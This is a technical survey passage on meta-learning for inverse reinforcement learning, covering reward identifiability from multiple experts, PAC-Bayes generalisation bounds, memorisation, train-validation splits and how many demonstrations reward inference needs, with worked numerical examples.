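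Now suppose builders swap the rooms. Under f′, the left door has a reward of −1 but leads to the study, for a total of 8, while the right door still has its reward of −9. An agent that optimises f′ therefore pushes the heavy left door and loses 1. With potential shaping, the −9 would apply to entering the study through either door, so the two terms would still cancel.

### Demonstrations from several environments

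As a remedy, Cao and colleagues propose observing two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors or dynamics. If the two settings differ enough, the reward is unique up to an added constant, which never affects the policy. An agent can then use the inferred reward in any other environment with the same states and actions.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in environments 1 and 2. It then stacks the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n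 is the number of states. There are 2n unknowns, one value per state for each expert, and the one left undetermined corresponds to the constant, which is harmless.

The difference between the environments can be modest. On a 100-square grid, two experts were enough when a random move replaced the intended one 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. Rolland and colleagues note that a single expert can be enough if the reward depends only on the state and the actions have sufficiently different effects.

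These theorems don't solve the corridor problem, because they assume that the expert's policy is known in every state. One reward function can describe both layouts only if the state includes the object's position as well as the robot's. Demonstrations with the object on the right then never visit half of the states, and the robot cannot reach them by walking. In a proof about trips of limited length, Cao and colleagues point out that the reward of an unreachable state cannot be identified because the data contain no actions taken there. Identifying the reward therefore requires demonstrations in new layouts, even if the dynamics never change.

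The object's position is also an *exogenous* variable, one that changes, if at all, independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward when such a variable is present. For instance, adding 5 to the reward for every square whenever the object is on the left would not change any decision, so no demonstration could reveal it. This particular ambiguity is harmless, which suggests that a robot does not need to identify the full reward.

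Rolland and colleagues' milder condition requires every reward that fits the first two experts to also produce an optimal policy in a given third environment. This holds exactly when observing an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further, and another comparison of matrix ranks can check it. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent in one of four directions. The reward was never fully identifiable. But after they had observed experts in four environments with different wind patterns, further experts added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward led to the optimal policy under a wind pattern that was not in the data. They conjecture that the number of environments needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

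Restricting the reward to a few known features also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the behavior of two experts was not enough to identify an unrestricted reward. When Rolland and colleagues limited the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, it became exactly identifiable. The restriction works only if the true reward is such a sum. In the corridor, a feature list that included "distance from the right end" could also bring back the original problem.

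### How many environments are enough?

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose unknown reward stays the same while the surroundings and a known extra reward change. They call each combination of surroundings and extra reward a task, although in this report's terms it is closer to a new environment. A single task can never identify the unknown reward.

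If the learning algorithm can choose the combinations, a few are enough. In every state, the expert can either stay or leave for a reference state worth zero. In each round, the algorithm adds a known bonus or penalty to each state's reward and checks whether the expert stays, which halves the range of possible values for that reward. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten rounds narrow each to a range of about 0.002. The algorithm searches all states at once, so the number of rounds does not grow with the size of the environment.

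An algorithm that cannot choose its environments may need far more demonstrations. In this setting, the person gives a demonstration only when the agent's proposed behaviour would lose more than ε. For a reward with d unknown weights, Amin, Jiang and Singh prove that the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) such mistakes. With ε = 0.1, that is about 100 mistakes for three weights and about two million for 400. These are worst-case limits, but a matching analysis shows that some growth with d is unavoidable. A reward built from a few shared features therefore needs much less variety than one with a separate value for every square.

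If the agent keeps facing the same environment and the same extra reward, it learns nothing new about the reward being inferred after the first demonstration. It doesn't need to, because copying the expert is already optimal. Problems arise only when the environment or the extra reward changes.

Changing the extra reward does not always help either. Suppose every possible route in an environment visits the plant exactly as often as the toolbox. The analysis by Amin, Jiang and Singh then implies that no demonstration in that environment can determine how much of the reward belongs to each, whatever extra reward is added. Determining this requires an environment where some routes visit one more often than the other.

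## Why can meta-training itself fail to carry over to new tasks?

Meta-training can help a model interpret an ambiguous demonstration by teaching it which goals are likely. If toolboxes were often the goal in the training tasks and plants never were, a single demonstration of a trip to a toolbox beside a plant is enough to identify the toolbox as the goal. But the model learns which goals are likely from a limited set of tasks, and if it overfits them, it will infer rewards less accurately on new tasks than on the training tasks.

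Most theory about this gap concerns meta-learning for regression and classification, so it applies to reward inference only by analogy. The direct evidence comes from experiments by Xu and colleagues.

### Tasks are the independent examples

Ten errands with 1,000 demonstrations each provide 10,000 recordings but only ten examples of what people want. If one errand in ten has a person as its destination, the probability that a meta-training set of N errands includes no such errand is 0.9ᴺ. That is 35% for ten errands and 0.5% for fifty, however many demonstrations each errand has. In the lane-change experiment of Wang and colleagues, N was 2, because the 6,000 demonstrations covered only two driving styles.

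Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, prove a bound that separates the number of tasks from the amount of data per task. PAC-Bayes results limit the expected loss of an algorithm that outputs a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_new ≤ L_train + A + B

A = average over tasks i of √( [D(H‖H₀) + E D(Qᵢ‖P) + log(2Nmᵢ/δ)] / [2(mᵢ − 1)] )

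B = √( [D(H‖H₀) + log(2N/δ)] / [2(N − 1)] )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_new | Expected loss on a new task, after learning it from its own data |
| L_train | Average loss on the data of the meta-training tasks, after learning each one |
| N, mᵢ | Number of meta-training tasks, and number of examples of task i |
| P | A prior, meaning a distribution over network weights from which the learning of each task starts |
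| Qᵢ | The distribution over weights after learning task i |
| H₀, H | Distributions over priors, before and after meta-training |
| E | Average over priors P drawn from H |
| D(X‖Y) | Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when X and Y are equal and grows as they differ |
| δ | The accepted probability that the bound fails |

A is the data term and shrinks as each task gets more examples. B is the task term and shrinks only with N. Suppose that D(H‖H₀) is 10, each task adds a divergence of 5, and δ is 0.05:

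| Tasks | Examples per task | Data term A | Task term B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.68 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

With ten tasks, B is still 0.94 even with 200 times as much data per task. Since the loss cannot exceed 1 here, the bound guarantees almost nothing. With five examples per task it guarantees nothing, and with one example the denominator of A is zero.

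Amit and Meir's experiments show the same dependence on tasks. They used images of handwritten digits, and each task assigned the ten labels to the digits in a different order. Each meta-training task had 60,000 images, and the new task had 2,000. Learning the new task from scratch gave an error of 2.27%. A prior learned from one or two tasks increased the error (negative transfer), while a prior learned from three or more reduced it, reaching 0.75% with five. In a second experiment, tasks differed in the order of their pixels, and swapping more pixels increased the number of tasks needed before the prior helped. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on how much the tasks vary, so three is not a general threshold.

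### Which assumptions fail for reward inference?

The bound assumes that all tasks, including the new one, are drawn independently from the same distribution. SpriteWorld's held-out tasks come close to this, except that their sprites are kept away from the edges, but the test with unseen sprites does not. In SUNCG, errands share houses, so 1,004 errands provide fewer than 1,004 independent examples of houses.

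The bound also requires the examples within each task to be independent. The steps of a trajectory depend on one another, so it is natural to treat a whole demonstration as one example, which leaves mᵢ, the number of examples in task i, at only a handful. Demonstrations from a single scene also share its layout, so the bound applies to further demonstrations in that layout but gives no guarantee for the evaluation environment.

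The theorem also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but the maximum entropy loss has no upper limit. Amit and Meir's classification loss is also unbounded, and they note that a guarantee still holds for a version capped at 1. For reward inference, that guarantee would bound the loss on demonstrations but not the expected value difference. Adversarial IRL fits the theorem even less well, because its loss depends on a policy that changes during training.

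The divergences grow with the size of the network. In Amit and Meir's model, every weight has a normal distribution, and moving a weight's mean by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation adds 0.005 to D(Qᵢ‖P). If all 680,000 or so weights of the SpriteWorld network moved that far, the total would be 3,400, and the data term would exceed 1 even with 1,000 demonstrations per task. The theorem also concerns random weights, whereas MandRIL outputs one fixed set of weights, whose divergence from a normal prior is infinite.

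A bound can still be useful as a training objective, since minimising it penalises priors that fit only the observed tasks, but its usefulness depends heavily on how tight it is. When Amit and Meir trained on an earlier, looser bound, the error on new label orders was 82.8%, because the divergence terms far outweighed the errors on the data. They leave the extension to reinforcement learning open.

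### When the scene gives away the answer

A method can also do well on every meta-training task without learning to use demonstrations. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorisation problem. It arises when the input alone reveals the answer during meta-training. In the complete form,

I(ŷ; S | x, θ) = 0

where I is mutual information, ŷ the prediction, S the new task's training data, x the input and θ the shared weights. Once the input and the shared weights are fixed, changing the training data has no effect on the prediction.

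In one of their tests, a model must predict how far an object has been rotated from its standard pose, which differs from object to object. A few labelled images of a new object are enough to work out its standard pose. But meta-training used only 50 objects, so a network could recognise each one and memorise its pose. Models that did this had a lower training error than models that used the labelled images, so choosing a model by its meta-training loss would favour the wrong one. On 15 new objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39. The error was 8.48 for a conditioning method, which summarises the labelled images and passes the summary to the predictor. Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to the conditioning method reduced its error only to 6.86.

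In few-shot classification, researchers usually prevent memorisation by shuffling the labels for each task. If a letter is class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next, the network has to use the examples. When Yin and colleagues gave each class a fixed label instead, MAML identified new handwritten characters from one example each with 7.8% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 classes.

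The same thing could happen with rewards. SpriteWorld's sprites are either buildings or characters. Imagine a simplified version in which every scene contains one of each, at equal distances from the agent, and the goal is always the building during meta-training. Reaching the goal earns 3 and reaching the other sprite earns nothing. One method learns "buildings are worth 3" and ignores the demonstration. Another learns "whatever the expert walked to is worth 3". For a held-out task, the expert walks to a marine instead of a factory:

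| Loss on an expert's demonstration, −log p | Meta-training task, goal is the building | Held-out task, goal is the character |
|---|---|---|
| Method that ignores the demonstration | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Method that uses the demonstration | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two methods have the same meta-training loss, even on new layouts and demonstrations, so the outer loop does not favor the second. Rearranging the sprites would not help, because the building remains the goal wherever it stands. The error appears in the adaptation environment itself, as soon as the held-out task begins. Xu and colleagues did not test a split between buildings and characters, so this example shows a possible failure rather than a measured one.

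How much this failure affects performance depends on the method. MandRIL adapts by comparing the expert's visits with those its current reward predicts. The difference is large for the marine demonstration, because the initial reward gives the expert's route to the marine a probability of only 0.05. If the reward were a table with one value per sprite, two gradient steps of size 1 would raise this probability to 0.25 and then 0.60. A conditioning network that never learned to use its extra input cannot correct itself this way. Yin and colleagues draw the same distinction for supervised learning, but add that MAML often fails in practice because memorisation leaves it with poor starting weights. PEMIRL's mutual-information term discourages memorisation by favouring codes that have a recognisable effect on behaviour.

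SpriteWorld leaves some room for memorisation, even though any of a scene's three sprites can be the goal and so, in principle, the image does not reveal the task. There are only 1,000 tasks and 161,700 possible trios, so on average only about three pairs of tasks would share a trio. A large enough network could therefore memorise the goal for almost every trio in meta-training.

### Swapping the demonstrations

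Complete memorisation implies that the reward stays the same when the demonstration changes, and an experimenter can check this directly:

1. Choose a scene with two possible goals and record a demonstration for each, from the same starting point.
2. Infer one reward from each demonstration, keeping the scene and the shared weights fixed.
3. Compare the routes that the two rewards produce, or measure the distance between the rewards with EPIC or STARC, so that potential shaping does not count as a change.
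4. Repeat the comparison with two demonstrations of the *same* goal from different starting points.

The last step provides a baseline. A method that uses demonstrations properly should change its inferred reward a lot when the goal changes and very little when only the starting point does. If both changes are close to zero, the method isn't using the demonstrations. If both are large, it is probably responding to details of the route.

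In the factory and marine example, the first method gives the same reward after either demonstration. The meta-training data contain no trip to the marine, so the experimenter has to record one specially. This is one reason ordinary validation on more tasks of the same kind would miss the problem.

A reward can change after a swap and still be wrong. For example, the reward from SpriteWorld's demonstration-conditioned network could change every time but still send the agent to the old coordinates in a rearranged scene. The test is more informative if the experimenter also plans with both rewards in the evaluation environment and checks that each leads the agent to its corresponding goal.

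Yin and colleagues diagnosed memorisation differently, by measuring accuracy on the meta-training tasks before any adaptation. High accuracy on those tasks but low accuracy on new ones indicates memorisation. MandRIL's low success rates before adaptation in SUNCG were measured on held-out errands, so they do not show how much the starting weights had memorised about the meta-training errands.

### A prior that is too narrow

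A method can pass the swapping test on its meta-training tasks and still have learned too narrow a range of goals. Suppose every scene now contains a factory, a depot and a marine, and the goal in meta-training is always one of the two buildings. The method needs the demonstration to tell which one, so the outer loop trains it to use the demonstration. But none of the 1,000 meta-training tasks has a character, such as the marine, as its goal.

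Bayesian inference shows what follows. A cautious estimate adds one imaginary task of each kind to the 1,000 and gives characters a probability of 1/1,002. With a reward of 3 for the goal, each demonstration that ends at the marine is exp(3), or about 20, times as likely if the marine is the goal as if either building is. The probability that the method assigns to the correct goal is then:

| Demonstrations | Equal prior on the three sprites | Prior from 1,000 building tasks |
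|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 91% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 89% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 99.4% |

The narrow prior causes a loss of 89 percentage points after one demonstration and less than one point after four. More meta-training tasks of the same kind would increase this loss. After a million building tasks, four demonstrations would raise the probability of the marine to only 14%. The loss is greatest with one or two demonstrations, which are the cases meta-learning is meant for.

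Amit and Meir's equations show how a prior becomes narrow. If the prior for a weight has mean μ_P and variance σ_P², and learning task i gives it mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the average divergence is smallest when

σ_P² = average over tasks of [σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ_P)²]

Where the tasks give a weight the same value, the second part vanishes and the prior becomes as narrow as the results for the individual tasks. A new task that needs a different value then adds (μᵢ − μ_P)²/(2σ_P²) to the divergence. For a weight that has to move by 1, this is 0.5 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 50 if it is 0.1. The single-task bound that Amit and Meir build on divides the divergence by 2(m − 1) and takes the square root. On its own, a divergence of 50 adds 2.5 to the bound with five examples and 0.11 with 2,000.

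In Amit and Meir's digit experiments, the learned priors adapted to what varied between the tasks. When the labels changed, the prior held the early layers nearly fixed and left the output layer flexible. When the pixels changed, the pattern was reversed. Each prior would probably slow learning on the other kind of task, although they did not test this.

### Should the inner and outer loops use different data?

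MandRIL scores each adapted reward on demonstrations that the inner loop did not use. This split leaves fewer demonstrations for each loop, and theoretical results differ on whether the benefit outweighs the loss of data.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?*, study linear regression tasks. The inner loop fits a weight vector to each task and penalises its distance from a common centre, which the outer loop learns. With a train-validation split, the expected outer loss equals the expected loss on new tasks, whatever the data look like. Without the split, the two can differ. Bai and colleagues construct a case with a single weight in which the unsplit method settles on the wrong centre for any number of examples per task, even with unlimited tasks.

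The result reverses when a noiseless linear model generates every task. Only the pull towards the centre then prevents the inner loop from fitting each task exactly. The remaining training error therefore reflects how far the centre is from the tasks, so the unsplit loss also leads to the right centre. Because the unsplit method also uses all the data in both loops, it has a lower excess loss when there are many tasks. Bai and colleagues prove that this holds even after tuning the penalty for both methods and the split for the method that uses one.

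Saunshi, Gupta and Hu (2021), in *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different kind of shared knowledge, where the outer loop learns which features to use and the inner loop learns how to weight them. The inputs have d dimensions, but all tasks depend on the same k of them (more generally, on a shared k-dimensional subspace), with k much smaller than d. Training with a split finds these k dimensions, so the number of examples a new task needs is proportional to k. Without a split, even a perfectly optimised outer loss may leave all d dimensions in use, and the number of examples needed may then grow with d.

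The two-route house shows why. Let one feature be +1 or −1 for the type of floor and another be +1 or −1 for the side of the house, and suppose that only the floor affects the true score. The inner loop sees one example with features (+1, +1) and a score of 1, and it chooses the smallest weights that fit:

| | Both features available | Floor type only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after the inner loop | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
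| Squared error on the same example | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error on (+1, −1), also with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unsplit loss is zero in both columns, so minimizing it does not favor dropping the side of the house. With a split, the loss differs between the columns only if the outer example comes from a layout with the sides reversed. Saunshi and colleagues' theorem meets this condition automatically because it assumes fresh random inputs for every example, but demonstrations from one scene do not satisfy that assumption.

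Both papers support their theory with experiments on few-shot image classification, but the experiments also disagree. Bai and colleagues got better results without splitting, and Saunshi and colleagues got better results with it. The methods differed in what the outer loop learned, so the results need not contradict each other. MandRIL's outer loop changes every weight in the network, including those that determine its visual features, so the analysis of Saunshi and colleagues is the closer analogy for reward inference. Human demonstrators are also unlikely to follow the maximum entropy model exactly, and this mismatch removes the condition under which Bai and colleagues proved that not splitting is better. Both points favour a split with different layouts, but neither theorem covers IRL.

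### Does more variety close the gap?

Recent evidence on task variety comes from meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent receives rewards while it practises a new task and improves over several attempts. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments and the number of reward functions separately in a 9×9 grid. Each environment scrambled the agent's view of the squares differently, and each reward function gave the squares random values. More of either improved performance on new tasks, but closing the gap between training tasks and new ones required many of both.

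In a more extreme case, the researchers trained agents to control a simulated walking robot with 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, but rewarded them only for walking forwards. In this report's terms, these were 10,000 environments of one task. The standard meta-reinforcement learning agent could walk with new bodies, but it had not learned that the goal could change, so it failed to respond to rewards for crouching or walking backwards.

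Their own method, MetaBFM, can approach a new task in two ways. In its reward-following mode, a trained network responds directly to the rewards it has received. In the other mode, MetaBFM approximates the reward as a weighted sum of learned features and estimates the weights by regression on those rewards. The second mode could adapt to crouching and walking backwards, but it needed many more than the two attempts per task that the agents had in training.

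MetaBFM infers tasks from rewards and its own experience, not from demonstrations. The largest experiment used recordings of previously trained agents as initial training data. The paper calls these recordings "demonstrations", but they do not specify the new task at test time.

That experiment used Meta-World, which has 50 kinds of manipulation task for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. MetaBFM matched the standard supervised method on the 45 kinds used for training, but its success rate on the five held-out kinds was close to zero in both modes. The 4,500 training variations covered only 45 different skills, each with 100 variations in the position of the goal or an object. In separate tests on six single skills, where only the hidden positions were new, MetaBFM succeeded almost every time.

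Grigsby and colleagues also gave the agent a simpler new goal in all 50 settings: moving the gripper to a hidden point. The regression mode kept improving over many attempts. All the target points were near positions the agent had already visited while exploring, so the result suggests that MetaBFM can infer a new reward when it already knows the necessary movements. It may have failed on the five held-out kinds because it lacked the skills, and not only because it misjudged the rewards. The main experiment was a single training run, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

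The distinction matters for IRL because a planner or a newly trained policy can produce the behaviour once the method has inferred the reward. A failure to produce new behaviour in Meta-World therefore does not show that a reward learned from demonstrations would fail on the same tasks. The grid and walking results are closer to the IRL case because the variety of reward functions made a difference there.

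### What the reward experiments measured

Xu and colleagues' tests rule out complete memorisation in SpriteWorld, because all the methods fitted the adaptation environment better with more demonstrations. A method that did not use its demonstrations could not have improved in this way. Partial memorisation remains possible, since a network can use the demonstrations and still be biased towards familiar combinations of sprites.

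Pre-training on more tasks did not help by itself. Pre-training one reward network on all the tasks together led to negative transfer in SpriteWorld, as it did in SUNCG. Pre-training on a single task gave about the same result as starting from random weights. MandRIL outperformed both kinds of pre-training.

This comparison measures how much the training objective helps at a single meta-training set size. Xu and colleagues did not report MandRIL's performance with 10 or 100 meta-training tasks, so the SpriteWorld results don't show how many tasks reward inference needs.

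## How does the number of demonstrations change the gap?

In meta-learning, "ten demonstrations" can mean ten for each meta-training task or ten for the new task. The outer loop learns what the N meta-training tasks have in common from m demonstrations of each. The inner loop infers the new task's reward from K demonstrations of that task. A laboratory collects the meta-training demonstrations once, but a user has to supply K demonstrations for every new task.

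Papers often use "number of demonstrations" for either K or m. The SpriteWorld thresholds of 10 and 20 are values of K. Ghasemipour and colleagues report their main SMILe results for m = 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations per meta-training task. In *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, Li and Burdick (2017) learn all their tasks together from the same number of demonstrations each, so m and K are equal. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict known rewards directly from demonstrations, and their algorithm has separate settings for m and K.

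| Experiment | Meta-training tasks | Demonstrations of each (m) | Demonstrations of the new task (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, SpriteWorld | 1,000 | Stored optimal policy | Varied |
| Wang and colleagues, lane change | 2 | 3,000 | 5 to 50 |
| Gleave and Habryka, gold and silver | 2 | 1,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, running speeds | 31 | 4, 16 or 64 | 1 to 4 |
| Li and Burdick, hilly terrain | 1 to 16 in total | 1 to 10 | Same as m |

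A larger m improves the shared knowledge but adds no information about the new task. *Learning Model Bias* (2019) shows that in supervised learning, when n tasks share a representation and are learned together, the number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/n, compared with a + b for a task learned alone. Adding tasks brings the number closer to a but never below it. With a = 2 and b = 18, a single task needs 20 examples, ten tasks need 3.8 each and 100 tasks need 2.2 each.

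### A Gaussian example

A model with one unknown number, the reward φ for tiles relative to carpet, shows how K demonstrations combine with a prior. Across tasks, φ has mean μ and variance 1. Each demonstration measures φ with independent noise of variance 4.

Without a prior, the best estimate is the average ȳ of the K readings, and its expected squared error is 4/K. A method that knows μ can do better by weighting each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The readings have a combined precision of K/4 and the prior has a precision of 1, so

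estimate = (K/4 × ȳ + 1 × μ) / (K/4 + 1) = (Kȳ + 4μ) / (K + 4)

The noise in ȳ and the distance between φ and μ both contribute to the error:

expected squared error = (K/(K + 4))² × 4/K + (4/(K + 4))² × 1 = 4/(K + 4)

Learning from scratch would need K + 4 demonstrations to reach the same error, so a correct prior replaces exactly four demonstrations here. In general, the number it replaces is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so priors help most when demonstrations are noisy and tasks are similar.

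Now suppose that the method has learned the wrong mean, and that the new tasks really centre on μ + b. The average squared distance between φ and μ rises from 1 to 1 + b², which adds 16b²/(K + 4)² to the error:

| Demonstrations (K) | No prior | Correct prior | Prior mean wrong by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
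| 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

With one demonstration, the correct prior cuts the error by 80%, while the wrong prior makes it larger than it would be with no prior. The example only illustrates the mechanism. Its variances do not come from SpriteWorld or any other experiment, and it has one unknown, far fewer than a reward network.

### When does learning from scratch catch up?

With a correct prior, learning from scratch never fully catches up. The difference in error with K demonstrations is 16/(K(K + 4)), which is 3.2 at one demonstration, 0.11 at ten and 0.03 at twenty. The two error curves look level once this difference is smaller than the uncertainty of the test. With 32 held-out tasks, as in SpriteWorld, the average error of the from-scratch estimate at K = 20 would have a standard error of about 0.05, larger than the 0.03 difference.

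With a wrong prior, the curves can cross. Comparing the two error formulas shows that the prior helps only while

K(b² − 1) < 4

If the prior's mean is wrong by 1 or less, the prior always helps. If the mean is wrong by 1.5, the prior helps with up to three demonstrations and hurts with four or more. If the mean is wrong by 3, the prior hurts even with one demonstration, which is negative transfer.

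A single mean can also be a poor prior when tasks fall into groups. *The Advantage of Conditional Meta-Learning for Biased Regularization and Fine-Tuning* (2020) analyses this case for linear models. Suppose half of the tasks centre on +3 and half on −3, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0, which is 3 away from each group's centre. A method that pulls towards 0 as if the variance were 1 has the error of 6.56 from the table. If the method uses the true overall variance of 10, its error after one demonstration falls to 2.86. Knowing which group the task belongs to would reduce the error to 0.80.

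A crossing can happen in a third way, even when the prior is correct. In the formula above, the weight on μ shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but MandRIL's pull towards its starting weights weakens only if it takes more gradient steps. If the weight on μ stays at one half, the expected error is 1/K + 0.25, so learning from scratch does better from the thirteenth demonstration on. *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* (2019) recommends, again for linear models, a pull that weakens as each task gets more data. It finds the largest benefit when tasks have little data and lie much closer to their common mean than to zero.

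### Two demonstrations of a gold and silver task

Gleave and Habryka used an explicit pull of this kind in their grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Each task i has a list θᵢ of rewards, one for every square, and the method penalises its squared distance from the average θ̄ across tasks. The update for each square is proportional to

(demonstrated visits − expected visits) − λ(θᵢ − θ̄)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. The update stops when the two parts balance. With λ = 0.1, the value they used in their main comparison, a square's reward can stay 1 above the average only if the expert visits the square 0.1 times more per trip than the model expects.

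One of the three rewards gave value to silver, one to gold and one to both. The agent moved as intended 80% of the time and slipped to each side 10% of the time. A single demonstration of the new reward led to a near-optimal policy in the best run, and two demonstrations did so in every run.

According to the paper's abstract, IRL on a single task needs "hundreds of demonstrations", but the experiment stopped at 100, where several single-task runs still had a negative total reward. The figure that compares the methods plots only the best of five runs, which makes an unreliable method look better than it is. If a method succeeds in 20% of runs, at least one of five runs will succeed 67% of the time. The figure therefore probably understates the advantage of learning the tasks together.

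Every method failed on the gold-only and silver-only rewards when it had no demonstrations of them. The average across the other tasks was therefore a poor guess for these rewards, but one or two demonstrations corrected it, probably because the average was wrong only about gold and silver.

Gleave and Habryka also varied λ, the strength of the pull, between 0.01 and 1. With few demonstrations, results varied widely between runs at both extremes. They expected this for the weakest pull, and they suggest that the strongest made the method too sensitive to the other tasks' demonstrations. By 20 demonstrations, every strength they tried gave near-optimal results. None of these curves measures the new-environment gap, because the grid never changed.

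In Gleave and Habryka's car experiment, more demonstrations did not fix the underfitting. The adversarial version of their method, Meta-AIRL, failed because single-task adversarial IRL also failed. They think adversarial IRL performs poorly when good behaviour takes two distinct forms, here driving left and driving right. When the good flag was always on the same side, single-task adversarial IRL already did well with a handful of demonstrations, so meta-learning could improve little on it.

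### More demonstrations per training task

SMILe also uses adversarial training, but it conditions on demonstrations instead of adapting weights. An encoder turns one or more demonstrations into a code, which both the discriminator and the policy take as input. Only the discriminator's training changes the encoder, because the discriminator is trained directly on the experts' behaviour, which gives a clearer signal about what matters in a demonstration. The policy learns to act on whatever code it receives. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this policy rather than training a new one on the inferred reward.

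In their HalfCheetah experiment, a simulated two-legged runner must hold a target speed. The meta-training speeds ran from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the test speeds ran from 0.05 to 2.95 in the same steps. The average error in speed was:

| Demonstrations per meta-training task | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning with the same type of encoder | 0.931 | 0.643 | 0.468 |
| SMILe, from states and actions | 0.181 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
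| SMILe, from states only | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.121 |

Raising the number of demonstrations per task from 4 to 16 reduced SMILe's error by about a third. Going from 16 to 64 made little difference relative to the standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.10. Behavioural cloning kept improving but still did much worse with 64 demonstrations than SMILe did with four. These demonstrations contained only every twentieth step, but giving SMILe all the steps of the 64 demonstrations did not reduce its error.

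Every test speed lies halfway between two training speeds, so the experiment tests interpolation. A runner that picked the nearest training speed and held it perfectly would have an error of 0.05, lower than any in the table. One that ignored its demonstration and always ran at 1.5 would have an error of 0.75. SMILe clearly uses the demonstrations, but the experiment cannot show whether it would work at a speed of 4.

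Ghasemipour and colleagues gave SMILe between one and four demonstrations of the new task and found "very little gain" from the extra ones. A single run already shows the target speed, so a second mostly repeats the same information.

The SMILe experiments also include a task designed so that one demonstration is not enough. A simulated four-legged ant sees two lists of four numbers and must walk to one of two places, depending on which list belongs to which class. The rule that separates the classes changes from task to task, and each demonstration shows the expert's answer for only one pair of lists. Given one to eight demonstrations, SMILe chose correctly in about two thirds of episodes, compared with half for behavioural cloning, which is no better than guessing.

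Li and Burdick varied the number of tasks and the number of demonstrations in a simulation where an agent crosses hilly terrain to reach a goal. The goal changes between tasks, but the reward for crossing each patch of ground stays the same. Their method learns a baseline reward shared by all tasks plus a deviation for each task, and they scored it by the correlation between inferred and true rewards. Sharing the baseline improved accuracy considerably. The best penalty on deviations, on average, was the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small deviations and linear for large ones. Unlike Gleave and Habryka's quadratic penalty, it stops pulling harder toward the baseline once a deviation is large, which suits tasks that differ mainly at the goal.

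Li and Burdick also applied the method to six patients with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight in instructed directions. The correlation between the inferred reward and the ideal reward for the instruction ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. They interpret this correlation as a measure of how well the patient followed the instruction, so a low value could come from the patient's difficulty in following it or from faulty inference.

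### What do theorems require?

Theoretical results on IRL count several different things, and few of them translate directly into K:

| Source | What it counts | Lower bound in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Observations needed to estimate the dynamics when the expert's policy is known | Proportional to S log S |
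| *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) | Samples needed to find all rewards that fit, with error ε | Proportional to H³S²A/ε² |
| *Reward Compatibility* | Samples of an unknown expert's actions | S |

If the bound of S, the number of states, applied to SpriteWorld's 400 squares, it would require 400 observed actions. That would take at least 27 demonstrations of 15 steps each, even if the expert never crossed the same square twice. The bounds describe the hardest possible problems, in which nothing learned about one state helps with another.

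Noise in the expert's choices further increases the number of demonstrations needed. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier theory assumed a perfectly rational expert, for whom a single observation in each state reveals the best action. If the expert instead takes the better of two routes 73% of the time, an observer who sees one choice will misjudge which is better 27% of the time. An observer who sees five choices and goes with the majority will still be wrong 13% of the time.

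The outlook is much better if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, the same rate as the 4/K in the Gaussian example. Earlier results guaranteed only 1/√n for a closely related loss, so halving the guaranteed loss took four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct, the error is also proportional to d, and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

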